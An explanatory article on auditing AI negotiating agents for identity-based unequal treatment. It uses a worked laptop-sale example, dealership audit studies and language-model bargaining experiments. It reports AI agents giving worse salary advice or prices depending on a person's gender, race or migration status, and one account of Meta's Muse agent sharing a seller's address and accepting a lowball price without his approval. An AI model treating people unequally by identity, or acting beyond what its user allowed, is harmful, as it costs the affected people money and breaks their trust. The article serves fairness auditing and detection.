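# Multi-turn and agentic identity-swap audits of negotiating AI agents

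## Bargaining agents and the identity-swap test

An identity-swap audit tests whether an AI agent treats people, or other AI agents, differently because of who they are or seem to be. The auditor changes only the signs of identity in a case, runs each version, and compares what the agent does. When the agent's job is to bargain, the auditor mostly checks whether one buyer pays more than another for the same thing or fails to get a deal at all.

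The *audited agent* is the AI system under test. The *counterpart* is the party it bargains with, which may be a person, another AI model or a script the auditor wrote. An *identity cue* is anything that states or suggests to the audited agent who the counterpart is, such as a name, a dialect or a model label.

### What a negotiating agent is

A negotiating agent is built on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. A developer or user adds instructions (what to sell, the lowest price to accept, what tone to take), usually some memory of earlier messages or deals, and sometimes tools, such as ones for searching listings or sending a payment. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts for a human principal, and study them as market participants that search, negotiate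 and transact.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents traded on behalf of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the company turned each person's answers into instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and haggled in ordinary English on the office messaging system, without human approval. In the one run whose trades the staff actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

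Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard. After the researchers adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set, these instructions made no statistically significant difference to the prices they got. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books, similarly found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. An audit result therefore applies to one model under one set of instructions, and it may not hold if the model changes.

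Consumers and companies already use such agents. Meta released Muse, a personal agent that books, buys and negotiates, in September 2026 (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, 2026). Later that month a user, Matt Robb, complained that Muse had agreed to a lowball price for a keyboard and given the buyer his address while running his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. A member of the Muse team replied that in similar past cases the agent had followed instructions and asked permission, but Robb disputes that it did so in his case (Constantin, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, 2026). Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate payment terms and discounts with suppliers, according to a rather promotional article in Procurement Magazine (2026).

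One sale like Robb's cannot show whether a different buyer would have got the same price. To find out, someone has to rerun the sale, changing only the buyer.

### Dividing the surplus

For example, suppose an AI agent is selling a used laptop for an owner who will accept no less than $600, and a buyer will pay up to $1,000. These figures are their *reservation prices*, the worst price each would accept. The $400 gap between them is the *surplus*, and any price in between divides it. At $780, the buyer pays $220 less than her limit, which is 55% of the surplus, and the owner gets $180 more than his minimum, which is the other 45%.

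In general, if the buyer's reservation price is B, the seller's is S and the price is p, then

buyer's share = (B − p) / (B − S)

seller's share = (p − S) / (B − S)

and the two shares add up to one. If the talks break down, neither side gains anything. Shares are handier than prices because they allow comparison across goods. A $20 difference is 5% of the surplus on this laptop and would be next to nothing on a house. In an experiment the auditor assigns both reservation prices and so knows the surplus exactly, whereas in a real market the buyer's limit is normally private.

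In the bargaining experiments of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept offers that would have left it with a loss, although it knew its own value or cost. In one such case, a safeguard blocked the trade and both sides received zero. The equivalent here would be a seller agent that accepts $580, which gives the buyer $420, or 105% of the surplus. An auditor has to decide beforehand how to handle such deals, because the choice can reverse a finding. If the agent favors one group of buyers so much that it keeps selling to them below $600, and a safeguard cancels those sales, these buyers end up with nothing and the data will make it look as if the agent discriminated against them.

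A *turn* is one message from one side. An *episode* is one negotiation, from the first message to a deal or a breakdown. A *series* is several episodes with the same counterpart, with memory carried between them. For example, the laptop buyer might return to buy a second laptop while the agent still has notes on how quickly she gave in the first time.

### From matched applications to a single prompt

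Social scientists used the identity swap to study people long before anyone applied it to language models. In the classic form, a researcher answers job advertisements with fictitious applications that match in everything relevant to the work but carry different names. In the best-known American example, a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names drew roughly 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Because the researchers had assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

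The test is in one respect easier to run on a language model than on a person. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so audits of employers have to use similar applications instead. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of earlier ones, so the auditor can send it the same words as often as needed and change only the identity cue.

In the simplest version, the *single-prompt swap*, the auditor changes the cue in one prompt and compares one reply with another. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) applied this design to requests for advice. Each request came in eight versions, one for each combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. The task description was the same in all eight.

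The single-prompt swap closest to bargaining is a salary test in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025). In each prompt, a user said they were applying for a specialist job in Denver in 2024 and asked what salary to request as an opening offer. The model had to reply with only a dollar figure. The ten jobs covered five fields at junior and senior level. Before the question came a short statement of who the user was: male or female; Asian, Black, Hispanic or White; expatriate, migrant or refugee. The researchers sent each version to each model 30 times, since the same prompt can produce different figures. Each run was one question and one answer, with no employer and no counteroffer.

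They then compared the personas within each group, pair by pair. That makes ten pairs for each of ten jobs, or 100 comparisons per model.

| Model | Pairs with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26 of 100 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 21 of 100 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 34 of 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 Plus | 30 of 100 |
| All four | 111 of 400 |

At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 significant pairs in 400, far fewer than the 111 found. Where the figures differed, they tended to be lower for women than for men, lower for people of color and Hispanic users, and lower for refugees than for expatriates. The researchers also combined the identities with the highest averages into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "Male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. Because these personas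 were chosen to be extremes, the result indicates how large the combined effects can be, not what a typical user would encounter.

Press coverage focused on gender. The first example in TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities* was that OpenAI's o3 model told a man to ask for $400,000 and an otherwise identical woman to ask for $280,000, but o3 is not among the models that the paper lists. In the paper's results for GPT-4o Mini, advice to men and women differed significantly for only one of ten jobs, while migration status made a significant difference for all ten, so an audit of gender alone would nearly have passed this model. Comparing three migration labels gives more chances to find a difference than comparing two sexes, but hardly enough to explain that gap.

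The results also depended on the task. When Sorokovikova and colleagues gave the models themselves a persona and tested them on multiple-choice knowledge questions, only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant, and only 2 remained so after correction for the number of tests. A model that shows little bias on a knowledge test can still give uneven advice about money.

All the models in the table date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times. The numbers illustrate the method well but are poor evidence about the agents people use at the end of 2026.

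### Whose identity, and which kind

The salary study varied the identity of the user, whom the model was supposed to help, whereas a negotiation audit varies the identity of the counterpart, whom the agent bargains against. Results from the first therefore don't predict results from the second in any simple way. A model that associates women with lower requests might, as the laptop seller, hold out longer against a woman because it predicts that she will give in, or it might concede more readily to her. Finding out which requires testing the model as a seller.

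The most familiar swaps are demographic, changing gender, ethnicity, age, nationality or migration status. The cue can be an explicit statement, as in the salary study, or an indirect signal, such as a first name.

Wealth is a different sort of cue because it carries information about the bargain. If the laptop buyer mentions she is furnishing a second home, a seller may reasonably guess that her limit is above $800. Charging her more could be ordinary commercial judgment, while charging more because of a surname usually is not. Deciding which differences are wrongful is separate from detecting them. A single cue can also signal more than one thing. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), an earlier audit of ChatGPT, varied the user's pronouns and the university they had attended, and a university's name can suggest both ability and family money.

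An audit may also swap whether the counterpart is a human or an AI. Real agents can leave this unclear. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) describes a call to a car dealership, shared by one user, in which Muse mentioned that it was calling on his behalf and transcribing the conversation but did not explicitly identify itself as an AI. A seller agent contacted by such a caller has to guess whether it is dealing with a human or an AI, and it may bargain differently depending on the guess.

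Finally, when the counterpart is an AI, the auditor can vary whether it appears to be the same model as the audited agent or a different one. An exchange in Anthropic's office market suggests why this is useful. One agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and explained that they were a gift for itself, Claude. The selling agent, also Claude, expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude" and was ready to deal. It might have responded the same way to any buyer offering $3. Checking this would require the same offer from a buyer that didn't identify itself as Claude.

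Swapping the label is different from swapping the model. In the same experiment, sellers running on Anthropic's larger model, Opus 4.5, got an average of $24.18 from buyers using the smaller Haiku 4.5 and $18.63 from buyers using Opus. The gap could equally mean that Opus treats a weaker model worse or that Haiku is bad at haggling and would have overpaid any seller.

### What a single reply cannot show

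Suppose the laptop agent opens at $950 for every buyer, whatever the name. A single-prompt swap would show no difference. But the agent might then come down in large steps for one buyer and small steps for another, and close at $780 with the first and $840 with the second. The first buyer takes 55% of the surplus and the second 40%. The opposite can also happen. The agent might ask one buyer for $950 and the other for $980, but if both bargain it down to $800, the difference in the first reply has no effect on the final price.

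There is some evidence that opening offers strongly affect outcomes. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) had language models bargain over several attributes at once. When the agents had the information, they worked out early and accurately what the other side valued, but they did not reliably use this to get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements. If that holds generally, a biased first number matters a lot, and the salary study measured something close to the right thing. However, the bargaining experiment did not vary anyone's identity, so it doesn't show whether an agent that starts out even-handed stays that way.

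Even comparing final prices can miss differences in how buyers are treated. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) put humans, language models and a statistical trading program into the same game and found that they could reach similar total gains while behaving very differently. The humans made strategic concessions out of a sense of fairness, while the language models played conservatively and accepted most offers. Similarly, two laptop buyers might both pay $780, but one might need only three friendly messages while the other needs twelve and must first prove that she can pay.

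A single reply also cannot show concessions, breakdowns or responses to pressure, because the counterpart has not yet answered. It cannot show whether a small difference grows over later turns, or how the agent will use its notes when the same buyer returns for the second laptop.

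## How unequal treatment can build up over a negotiation

### Slower concessions

Suppose the laptop agent opens at $980 with every buyer. Its owner will still accept $600, so it has $380 to give away. With one buyer the agent closes 10% of the remaining distance to $600 in each *round*, meaning one offer from each side. With another buyer, who differs only in name, it closes 8%. After n rounds its asking price is

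price = 600 + 380 × (1 − r)^n

where r is the share of the distance it closes per round.

| Round | Price at 10% | Price at 8% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | $980 | $980 | $0 |
| 1 | $942 | $950 | $8 |
| 3 | $877 | $896 | $19 |
| 8 | $764 | $795 | $31 |
| 11 | $719 | $752 | $33 |

An audit of first replies covers only the top row, so it finds no difference in treatment. If both sales close after eight rounds, the first buyer gets 59% of the surplus and the second gets 51%. The second buyer would hardly notice, because each concession they receive is at most $7.60 smaller than the first buyer's.

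The gap grows fastest at the start, reaching 60% of its eight-round size after three rounds. It peaks around round eleven and then shrinks, because both prices are heading for $600. AI agents often settle quickly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained with each other over supply contracts for just under three rounds on average. In a market with such short talks, an eight-round test would exaggerate the harm done by slow concessions.

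An identity cue could also change how far the agent is willing to lower its price. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) fits each negotiator's offers to an S-shaped curve, with one number for the pace of concessions and another for their total size. Suppose the laptop agent concedes to the second buyer at the full 10% but treats $650 as its floor. After eight rounds it asks $792, almost the same as the slow conceder's $795. If the talks continue, the gap between the two buyers' prices eventually closes with the slow conceder but approaches $50 with the higher floor. An auditor who keeps only the round-eight price cannot distinguish slower concessions from a higher floor.

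### The car-dealership audits

In *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), Ayres and Siegelman tested human sellers for this kind of treatment. They sent 38 testers to bargain for 306 new cars at 153 dealerships in the Chicago area. The testers worked in pairs that always included a white man. Both members of a pair bargained for the same model at the same dealership, usually within a few days of each other.

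The researchers made the testers as alike as possible. All were between 28 and 32, had three or four years of education after high school, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and told the dealer early on that they had their own financing. They spent two days memorizing and practicing a script. They did not know that the study was about discrimination or that someone else would visit the same dealer.

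Each tester bargained from a fixed script. The tester waited for the dealer's opening offer and five minutes later countered with the researchers' estimate of what the car had cost the dealer. At some dealerships, each later counteroffer was the average of the dealer's and tester's last offers. At others, the tester raised the bid each time by 20% of the gap between it and the sticker price, whatever the dealer did. The test ended without a purchase when the dealer tried to accept an offer or refused to go on.

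| Tester | Dealer's profit at opening offer | Dealer's profit at final offer | Average concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 | $455 (45%) |
| White women | $1,127 | $657 | $471 (42%) |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 | $362 (27%) |
| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 | $289 (15%) |

The differences between white men and Black testers were statistically significant at both stages, but those between white men and white women were not. In 43.5% of the pairs, the opening offer the white man received was better than the final offer the other tester got by haggling.

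Black men started from the highest price and got the smallest concessions, which looks like the laptop example on top of a biased opening. But the evidence for unequal concessions is weak, because the differences were not statistically significant and most of the final gap was there from the start. The opening gap made up $935 of the final $1,101 for Black men (85%) and $318 of $411 for Black women (77%). When Ayres and Siegelman compared testers only with their own partners, the gap for Black men was $1,061 at both the opening and the end, while the gap for Black women grew from $281 to $405. A cheaper study that recorded only opening offers would have detected most of the discrimination in these showrooms.

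It might still have misjudged who fared worst. In a 1991 Chicago test, dealers asked Black women for more than three times the markup they asked of white men, and Black men for more than twice. In Ayres (1995), a larger study meant to extend that test, Black men fared worst.

Ayres and Siegelman lean towards the explanation that dealers were guessing customers' reservation prices, the most they would pay. A dealer who thinks that a certain kind of customer knows less about haggling, or dislikes it more, can profit by starting high. Dealers opened at the full sticker price with only 9% of white men but 29% of the other testers, which fits this explanation. Testers also reported some openly racist or sexist remarks, and Ayres and Siegelman do not think their data strongly support any single theory.

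### Extra demands and breakdowns

Some of the unequal treatment did not appear in the prices. Dealers asked 40.2% of the testers who were not white men to sign a purchase order, against 27.6% of white men, and asked 37.7% for a deposit, against 25.6%. They were more than two and a half times as likely to ask these testers how they had got to the dealership. Sessions with these testers lasted 40.8 minutes on average, compared with 36.2 for white men.

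A laptop agent that makes only one buyer prove she can pay would be doing the same. Buyers' answers to questions can also affect the price. In the dealership study, testers whose answers revealed that they owned no car got final offers about $127 higher, and those who mentioned visiting other dealers got offers about $122 lower. Both estimates are too uncertain to rely on, but the mechanism is plausible, because an agent that asks one group more questions collects more information to use against them.

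Dealers were also more likely to stop bargaining with testers who were not white men. They tried to accept an offer in 25.6% of the sessions with white men and in 14.9% of the others, and refused to bargain further in the rest. A test ended once the dealer tried to accept, so the study could not measure how much lower that dealer would have gone. Ayres and Siegelman point out that this happened more often with white men, which makes their estimate of the gap too small.

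Slow concessions can cause a negotiation to fail. Suppose both laptop buyers refuse to pay more than $800 and give up after seven rounds. By then the agent is asking the first buyer for $782, so she buys, but it is asking the second for $812, so he leaves. The first buyer values the laptop at $1,000 and so gains $218, while the second gains nothing. This gap results from a difference of two percentage points in the concession rate. If the auditor compares prices only among completed sales, the data will exclude the buyer who was treated worst.

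Other buyers may never get as far as an offer. In *Race, Sexual Orientation, and Intersectionality in Distributive Negotiation Outcomes for Men* (2026), researchers wrote to 3,000 used-car sellers on Craigslist, an American classified-ads site, posing as fictitious men of varying race and sexual orientation. They recorded whether each seller replied, whether the two sides negotiated, and at what price. An audit that starts from the first offer would miss any buyer the seller ignores.

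### A counterpart who reacts

The car testers stuck to their script however the dealer treated them. Ordinary buyers respond to treatment, and their response changes the deal.

Splitting the difference is one such response. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) had copies of GPT-4 bargain over a price and found that each new proposal tended to be near the average of the last two. Suppose both laptop buyers open at $620 and then split the difference each round. The buyer facing the 10% seller bids $781, $844 and $861, and the seller accepts the last bid because its own next offer would have been $849. The buyer facing the 8% seller pays $875. The gap is $14 instead of $31, mostly because the talks ended after three rounds, but both buyers pay far more than they would have by holding out.

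A buyer's reaction to unequal treatment can also leave her worse off. In the Craigslist experiment, sellers who did negotiate reached similar final prices with every group but wrote less politely to Black and East Asian buyers. Chicago Booth's *how your identity might shape your next negotiation*, a feature on the study, describes a follow-up in which the researchers showed people a sample of the sellers' messages. The ruder messages made people less willing to start a negotiation in future. A buyer could also become discouraged partway through a negotiation and accept a price she would otherwise have contested.

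An auditor also cannot count on badly treated counterparts to complain. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) used GPT-4o as both buyer and seller to compare ordinary price negotiations with ones where the seller opened high. The high opening raised the agreed price, yet the buyer's satisfaction score was higher in 32 of 50 cases. The researchers suggest that the buyer took credit for bringing the price down from the inflated figure. These ratings came from a model and may not carry over to people, but they are a reason to measure the deal itself as well as the buyer's satisfaction.

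Ayres and Siegelman caution that their testers all bargained in the same way. If Black and white customers normally bargain differently, the discrimination they face could be larger or smaller than the study found.

### An identity test with a bargaining model

Khaki and Choi (2026) ran a test similar to the dealership audit on a language model. They had GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, play a buyer–seller game with male and female agents who were White, Black, Asian or Latino. Either side made more profit when it knew the other's gender or race than in the baseline, where neither side knew.

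The following figures come from OwnYourAI's *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems*, a vendor's summary that shares the paper's title. They are second-hand, so readers should check them against the paper before relying on them. In the identity-blind baseline, the seller opened at $48.50, the talks took 4.20 turns on average and the seller made $5.85. Sellers who knew the buyer's identity opened higher with women and Latino buyers. They made $1.03 more from Latino buyers than from White buyers, about 18% of the baseline profit.

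The correlation between the buyer's counteroffer and the final price also fell, from 0.89 in the baseline to 0.14 when identities were known. OwnYourAI attributes this to a fixed $50 offer. If the drop is real, knowing who was on the other side changed how the agents arrived at a price, not just their opening offers.

The $1.03 can be read as the seller's bias against Latino buyers only if the buyers were labeled as Latino without also playing the part. The abstract refers to "male and female agents from four racial groups" and later to giving buyers an "additional persona", which suggests that the buyer model was told which identity it had. If so, it could easily have bargained differently as a Latino woman than as a White man, and the $1.03 would then combine the seller's treatment with the buyer's own behavior.

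In another part of the same study, Khaki and Choi told buyers to act desperate and plead. According to OwnYourAI, these buyers made counteroffers that were 13% lower, kept talking 23% longer and gained between $6.13 and $6.65. That is about six times the $1.03 gap between Latino and White buyers. A small change in how the buyer model bargained under different identities would therefore be enough to produce the whole gap, even if the seller treated all buyers the same.

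### Bias that comes and goes

The laptop agent is biased by the same amount in every round, but real models may be less consistent. The best evidence on timing comes from conversation rather than bargaining. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 240 stereotypes about age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the user's side of each dialogue. It was given the stereotype, told not to state it outright, and based each new question on the tested model's previous answer. GPT-4o mini also judged whether each answer endorsed or reinforced the stereotype. On a sample of 125 answers, its verdicts agreed reasonably well with those of three human raters, all of whom co-wrote the paper.

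When the researchers extended the dialogues from five turns to ten, another 8% to 11% of dialogues, depending on the model, produced their first biased answer. In 5% to 10% of all dialogues, bias returned after at least one unbiased answer. The share of biased answers rose and fell from turn to turn with no steady trend.

Bias also appeared more often in dialogues than in single questions. Gemma3-12B gave a biased answer to 3.3% of direct single questions, while 20% of its five-turn dialogues contained at least one. Most of that difference could come from having five chances instead of one, since five independent tries at 3.3% each would produce at least one biased answer about 16% of the time. For Llama3.1-8B, the same calculation predicts 19%, and the observed rate was 18.75%. For Qwen3-8B, it predicts 50%, far above the 18% that Hida and colleagues observed. The comparison is rough because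 the single questions raised the stereotype directly and the dialogues did not. Still, it suggests that a longer conversation gives a model more chances to produce a biased answer without necessarily making it more biased.

*Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that bias rose in later turns. It used dialogues, some from the FairMT-Bench benchmark, in which the user messages were fixed in advance. One FairMT-Bench category gives the model stereotyped misinformation in early turns and tests the model in the last turn, so the scripted messages may cause at least part of the rise.

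Neither study involved money. A brief lapse can matter more when an agent negotiates a price, because each offer starts from the last one, whereas in a conversation a good answer can follow a biased one. Suppose the laptop agent concedes 10% per round to both buyers but gives the second buyer nothing in round four. That opens a $28 gap. Even if the agent treats both buyers alike from then on, the second buyer's price is still $18 higher after round eight. An auditor who examined only the later concessions would find equal percentages and conclude that the agent had treated the buyers equally.

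### When the opening offer decides the price

There is a good argument that most multi-turn testing is unnecessary. If the first offer largely determines the final one, an auditor can test only first offers, which takes much less work, and miss little. This would have worked fairly well in the dealership study.

Cosentino and colleagues provide the main evidence from AI agents. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, with the model Qwen3-235B on both sides, they compared the final price with how much weight the buyer put on price, how much the seller did, and the first price either side proposed. Only the first proposed price strongly predicted the final price. They show this in a scatter plot without giving a coefficient, and they did not report this result when they repeated their main experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

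*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also found that opening offers were highly predictive of final agreements, across several frontier models and three bargaining games. The older GPT-4 experiments in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* found a rank correlation of 0.716 between first and final price. That is strong, but its square is 0.51, so the ranking of opening prices leaves about half of the variation in the ranking of final prices unexplained.

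Opening and deal prices could also be correlated because sellers who open high tend to bargain hard afterwards. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) avoids this problem by fixing the opening price. Sellers offered a camera at either $550 or $520, and the higher opening generally led to higher deal prices, so the opening price seems to have an effect of its own.

The single-prompt swap should work best as a shortcut when the audited agent already knows who the counterpart is, picks its own opening figure, and then bargains briefly over price alone. A bias in the opening figure is then likely to remain in the final price, and the swap catches much of the gap. An auditor can check this by running full negotiations on a small part of the sample.

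It fails completely in the laptop example, where the opening is the same for everyone. Identical openings are common. An item on Facebook Marketplace has one listed price, which the seller set before any buyer wrote in. The correlations above come from negotiations where opening offers vary, so they don't apply here. Any difference in how buyers are treated has to arise after the opening. The same is true when the identity cue comes late, for instance when the buyer gives her name to arrange the pickup and then asks for a last discount.

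The outcome also depends on the other party. When the buyer made the first offer in the camera experiment, the average deal price was lower still, and the seller's first reply was already a counteroffer. Some buyers also resist a high opening offer. In one apartment negotiation from *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, the seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer $1,530. With GPT-4o as the buyer, the seller opened at $2,850 and they settled at $2,400. When OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was the buyer, it kept pushing towards its own target. An audit that measured only first offers would overstate the harm to such a buyer.

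Finally, the two sides may negotiate over more than price. The car sales in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment had ten terms, including the warranty, the interior and the service package. When the two sides wanted different options, the buyer got its preferred option in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. The researchers checked prices for two features, the model and the interior, and found that sellers who gave in did not recover the loss through a higher price. Final prices differed by less than $1,000 on average. An agent could therefore quote two buyers the same opening price, close at the same final price, and give only one of them the extended warranty.

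## Deciding what to compare when the counterpart reacts

An auditor who swaps the identity cue in a negotiation can keep everything else the same only until the agent's first reply. Suppose the laptop agent gets the same opening message from two buyers, one signing as Greg and the other as Jamal. It quotes both $950 but also asks Jamal whether he has the money ready. Greg replies with a bid and Jamal with an explanation, and from then on the agent is responding to two different conversations. If it asks Jamal for $40 more in round five, the reason could be his name or something he said, and what he said depends partly on how the agent treated him.

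The auditor therefore has to decide what to hold equal. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, use an invented medical example to show that this choice can reverse a finding. A nurse interviews each patient and writes a file, which a doctor uses to decide whether to recommend a cancer screening. One economist gives the doctor identical files for Black and white patients and finds that white patients get somewhat fewer recommendations. A second has the patients give the nurse identical answers but lets the nurse write the files, and finds that white patients get slightly more recommendations because the nurse describes their histories in more serious language. A third compares patients with the same actual cancer status and finds a much larger gap in favor of white patients, largely because Black patients are less likely to know their family's medical history.

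All three economists' approaches are valid. The first tests the doctor alone, the second tests the doctor and the nurse together, and the third includes everything that affects what the doctor knows about the patient. Similarly, an auditor of a negotiating agent must choose whether to give Greg and Jamal the same moves, the same way of reacting, or the same conversation so far.

### Three comparisons

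The simplest option is a scripted counterpart that makes the same moves under both names. Write P(name, m) for the final price when the agent sees that name and the buyer makes the moves m, and E for the average over repeated runs. Then

fixed-script effect = E[P(Jamal, m)] − E[P(Greg, m)]

A fixed script keeps the buyer's behavior the same in both conditions, so that behavior cannot explain a gap between them. The script is therefore the best way to find out whether the agent itself treats the two names differently.

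Requiring testers to make the same moves is stricter than requiring them to follow the same rule. Castillo, Petrie and colleagues (2013), in *Gender differences in bargaining outcomes*, point out that if a buyer splits the difference, as some of Ayres and Siegelman's testers did, a higher opening price from the seller leads to higher bids, so the final price partly reflects the opening price. Their own buyers, hailing taxis in Lima, named one price and repeated it until the driver accepted or drove off.

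Such a script can make the bargaining unrealistic. In the Lima experiment, 62.5% of the negotiations failed, compared with 29% of the ordinary negotiations the researchers watched on the same streets. A script also cannot answer questions. If the agent asks Jamal whether he has the money and gets another bid in reply, it may treat him as evasive. Careful script writing reduces this problem but does not remove it.

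The auditor can instead use a reactive counterpart, such as a second AI model that has one set of instructions and one reservation price and does not know which name the agent sees. If M(name) stands for the moves this buyer makes when the agent sees that name, then

total effect = E[P(Jamal, M(Jamal))] − E[P(Greg, M(Greg))]

The total effect is how much more Jamal ends up paying if he bargains like the buyer model. Its main weakness is that it depends on the buyer model, and a different one may produce a different gap. It also doesn't show when in the conversation the unequal treatment began. If the buyer model is given the name and plays the part, as seems to have happened in Khaki and Choi's experiment, the result mixes the agent's behavior with the buyer model's role-play.

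Restricting the total comparison to conversations in which Greg and Jamal behaved alike, or adjusting it statistically for their tone, can hide part of how the agent treated them. A buyer may become irritable, for example, because the agent has asked him twice whether he can pay. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) describes a court case that depended partly on this kind of adjustment. The US Department of Justice had accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of discriminating against Latinos, and the department's expert analyzed 20,059 traffic-stop forms to see whether Latino drivers fared worse once an officer had stopped them. The judge objected that the analysis did not account for factors such as the driver's attitude towards the officer. But that attitude may be a response to how the officer treats the driver, in which case adjusting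 for it hides part of the treatment.

The third comparison uses a recorded conversation. The auditor shows the agent the same history h under each name and compares only its next offer, O:

one-turn replay effect = E[O(Jamal, h)] − E[O(Greg, h)]

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines disparity as the difference in results when a step is rerun with only the demographic signal changed. The tests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, with each decision made in a single model call and no negotiation. Across four models and 7,909 decisions, the only consistent group differences were small ones in hiring, where candidates with white men's names received the lowest scores.

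In a negotiation, a replay takes little compute and shows in which round the name makes a difference, but the history was produced under another identity. Suppose the recording comes from a sale to Greg in which the agent has been friendly and has already come down to $820. Jamal might rarely have got that far. When the auditor puts his name on the transcript, the agent appears to have been generous to Jamal and may continue in the same way. The replay would then show no bias, even though Jamal's own negotiations go badly from the start. A recording of a sale to Jamal has the opposite problem, because the agent has to continue an awkward conversation under Greg's name.

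An auditor should replay conversation histories produced under each name and report the results separately. Adding up the one-turn effects does not give the effect on the final price, because a difference in round two alters all later rounds. To see how a difference develops, the auditor needs a *fork*, in which copies of the conversation continue separately under each name.

### A $12 gap and a $31 gap

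Suppose the auditor runs the laptop sale many times and finds that Jamal pays $12 more than Greg under a fixed script (3% of the $400 surplus) and $31 more with reactive buyers (almost 8%).

The name on the messages caused the whole $31, both the $12 that one might attribute to the agent's bias and the $19 that one might blame on the buyer's bad bargaining. The buyer model had the same instructions in both conditions and did not know the name, so, apart from chance, it could make different moves only because the agent had written different things to it. If Jamal raises his bid too quickly after the agent questions his finances, the agent's question prompted the raise.

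The auditor also can't attribute the full $19 to the buyer's reactions, because the script and the reactive buyer may differ in other ways. If the script ends after three rounds and the reactive buyer usually continues for eight, an agent that concedes more slowly to Jamal will produce a bigger gap with the reactive buyer, even if this buyer makes the same moves under both names.

To separate these explanations, the auditor can record the buyer's moves from the reactive runs and play them back as scripts under the other name. The average prices might look like this:

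| Name the agent sees | Moves recorded under Greg | Moves recorded under Jamal |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | $780 | $788 |
| Jamal | $797 | $811 |

The $780 and the $811 come from the original runs, and the other two prices come from playbacks. With the moves recorded under Greg, changing the name to Jamal adds $17. Replacing those moves with the ones recorded under Jamal adds another $14. By this calculation, $14 of the $19 comes from the buyer's reactions. The remaining $5 is the difference between the name's effect with the moves recorded under Greg ($17) and its effect with the original script ($12).

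The auditor could also change the moves first. This adds $8, and changing the name then adds $23. Both calculations are correct and total $31, but the splits differ because the name matters more when the buyer makes the moves recorded under Jamal, perhaps because he concedes earlier and gives the agent more room to exploit those concessions. The auditor should report both splits, or their averages of $20 for the name and $11 for the moves. As with any script, a recorded message in a playback may also answer a question that the agent has not asked this time.

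This assumes that the $19 difference is real. If each of the two gaps has a standard error of $5 and the runs are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about $7 and a 95% confidence interval of about $5 to $33. That interval is too wide to infer much about how the $19 divides.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren and colleagues developed a similar calculation for discrimination in labor markets. *Direct discrimination* occurs when a decision-maker treats members of two groups differently although everything else it sees is the same. *Systemic discrimination* arises when direct discrimination in other decisions has changed what this decision-maker sees. *Total discrimination* is the sum of the two. As in the laptop example, the split between them can depend on the order of the calculation.

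In one experiment, Bohren and colleagues used a language model to write recommendation letters for fictitious job applicants. The language of the letters differed depending on whether the applicant's name was male or female. Hiring managers then assessed men with letters written for men, women with letters written for men, and women with letters written for women. They assigned the men 21% higher wages than the women with letters written for women. When the women had letters written for men, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Almost all the discrimination came from the letters, so an ordinary audit that gave everyone the same letter would have missed it.

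A second experiment found a more even split. The researchers sent applications to automotive firms. Among applicants without work experience, those with typically white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with typically Black names. Among applicants with experience, the gap was only 4 points. But experience raised the callback rate by 10 points, and discrimination in the first round of hiring makes it harder for Black applicants to get experience. After estimating how callbacks turn into jobs, the researchers concluded that about half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic.

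In a negotiation, the transcript has the same role as the recommendation letter, because the agent reads it before each offer and its contents depend on how the agent treated the buyer earlier. A one-turn replay measures direct discrimination in a single round. The fixed-script effect also includes the influence of the agent's earlier offers on its later ones, and the total effect adds the buyer's reactions.

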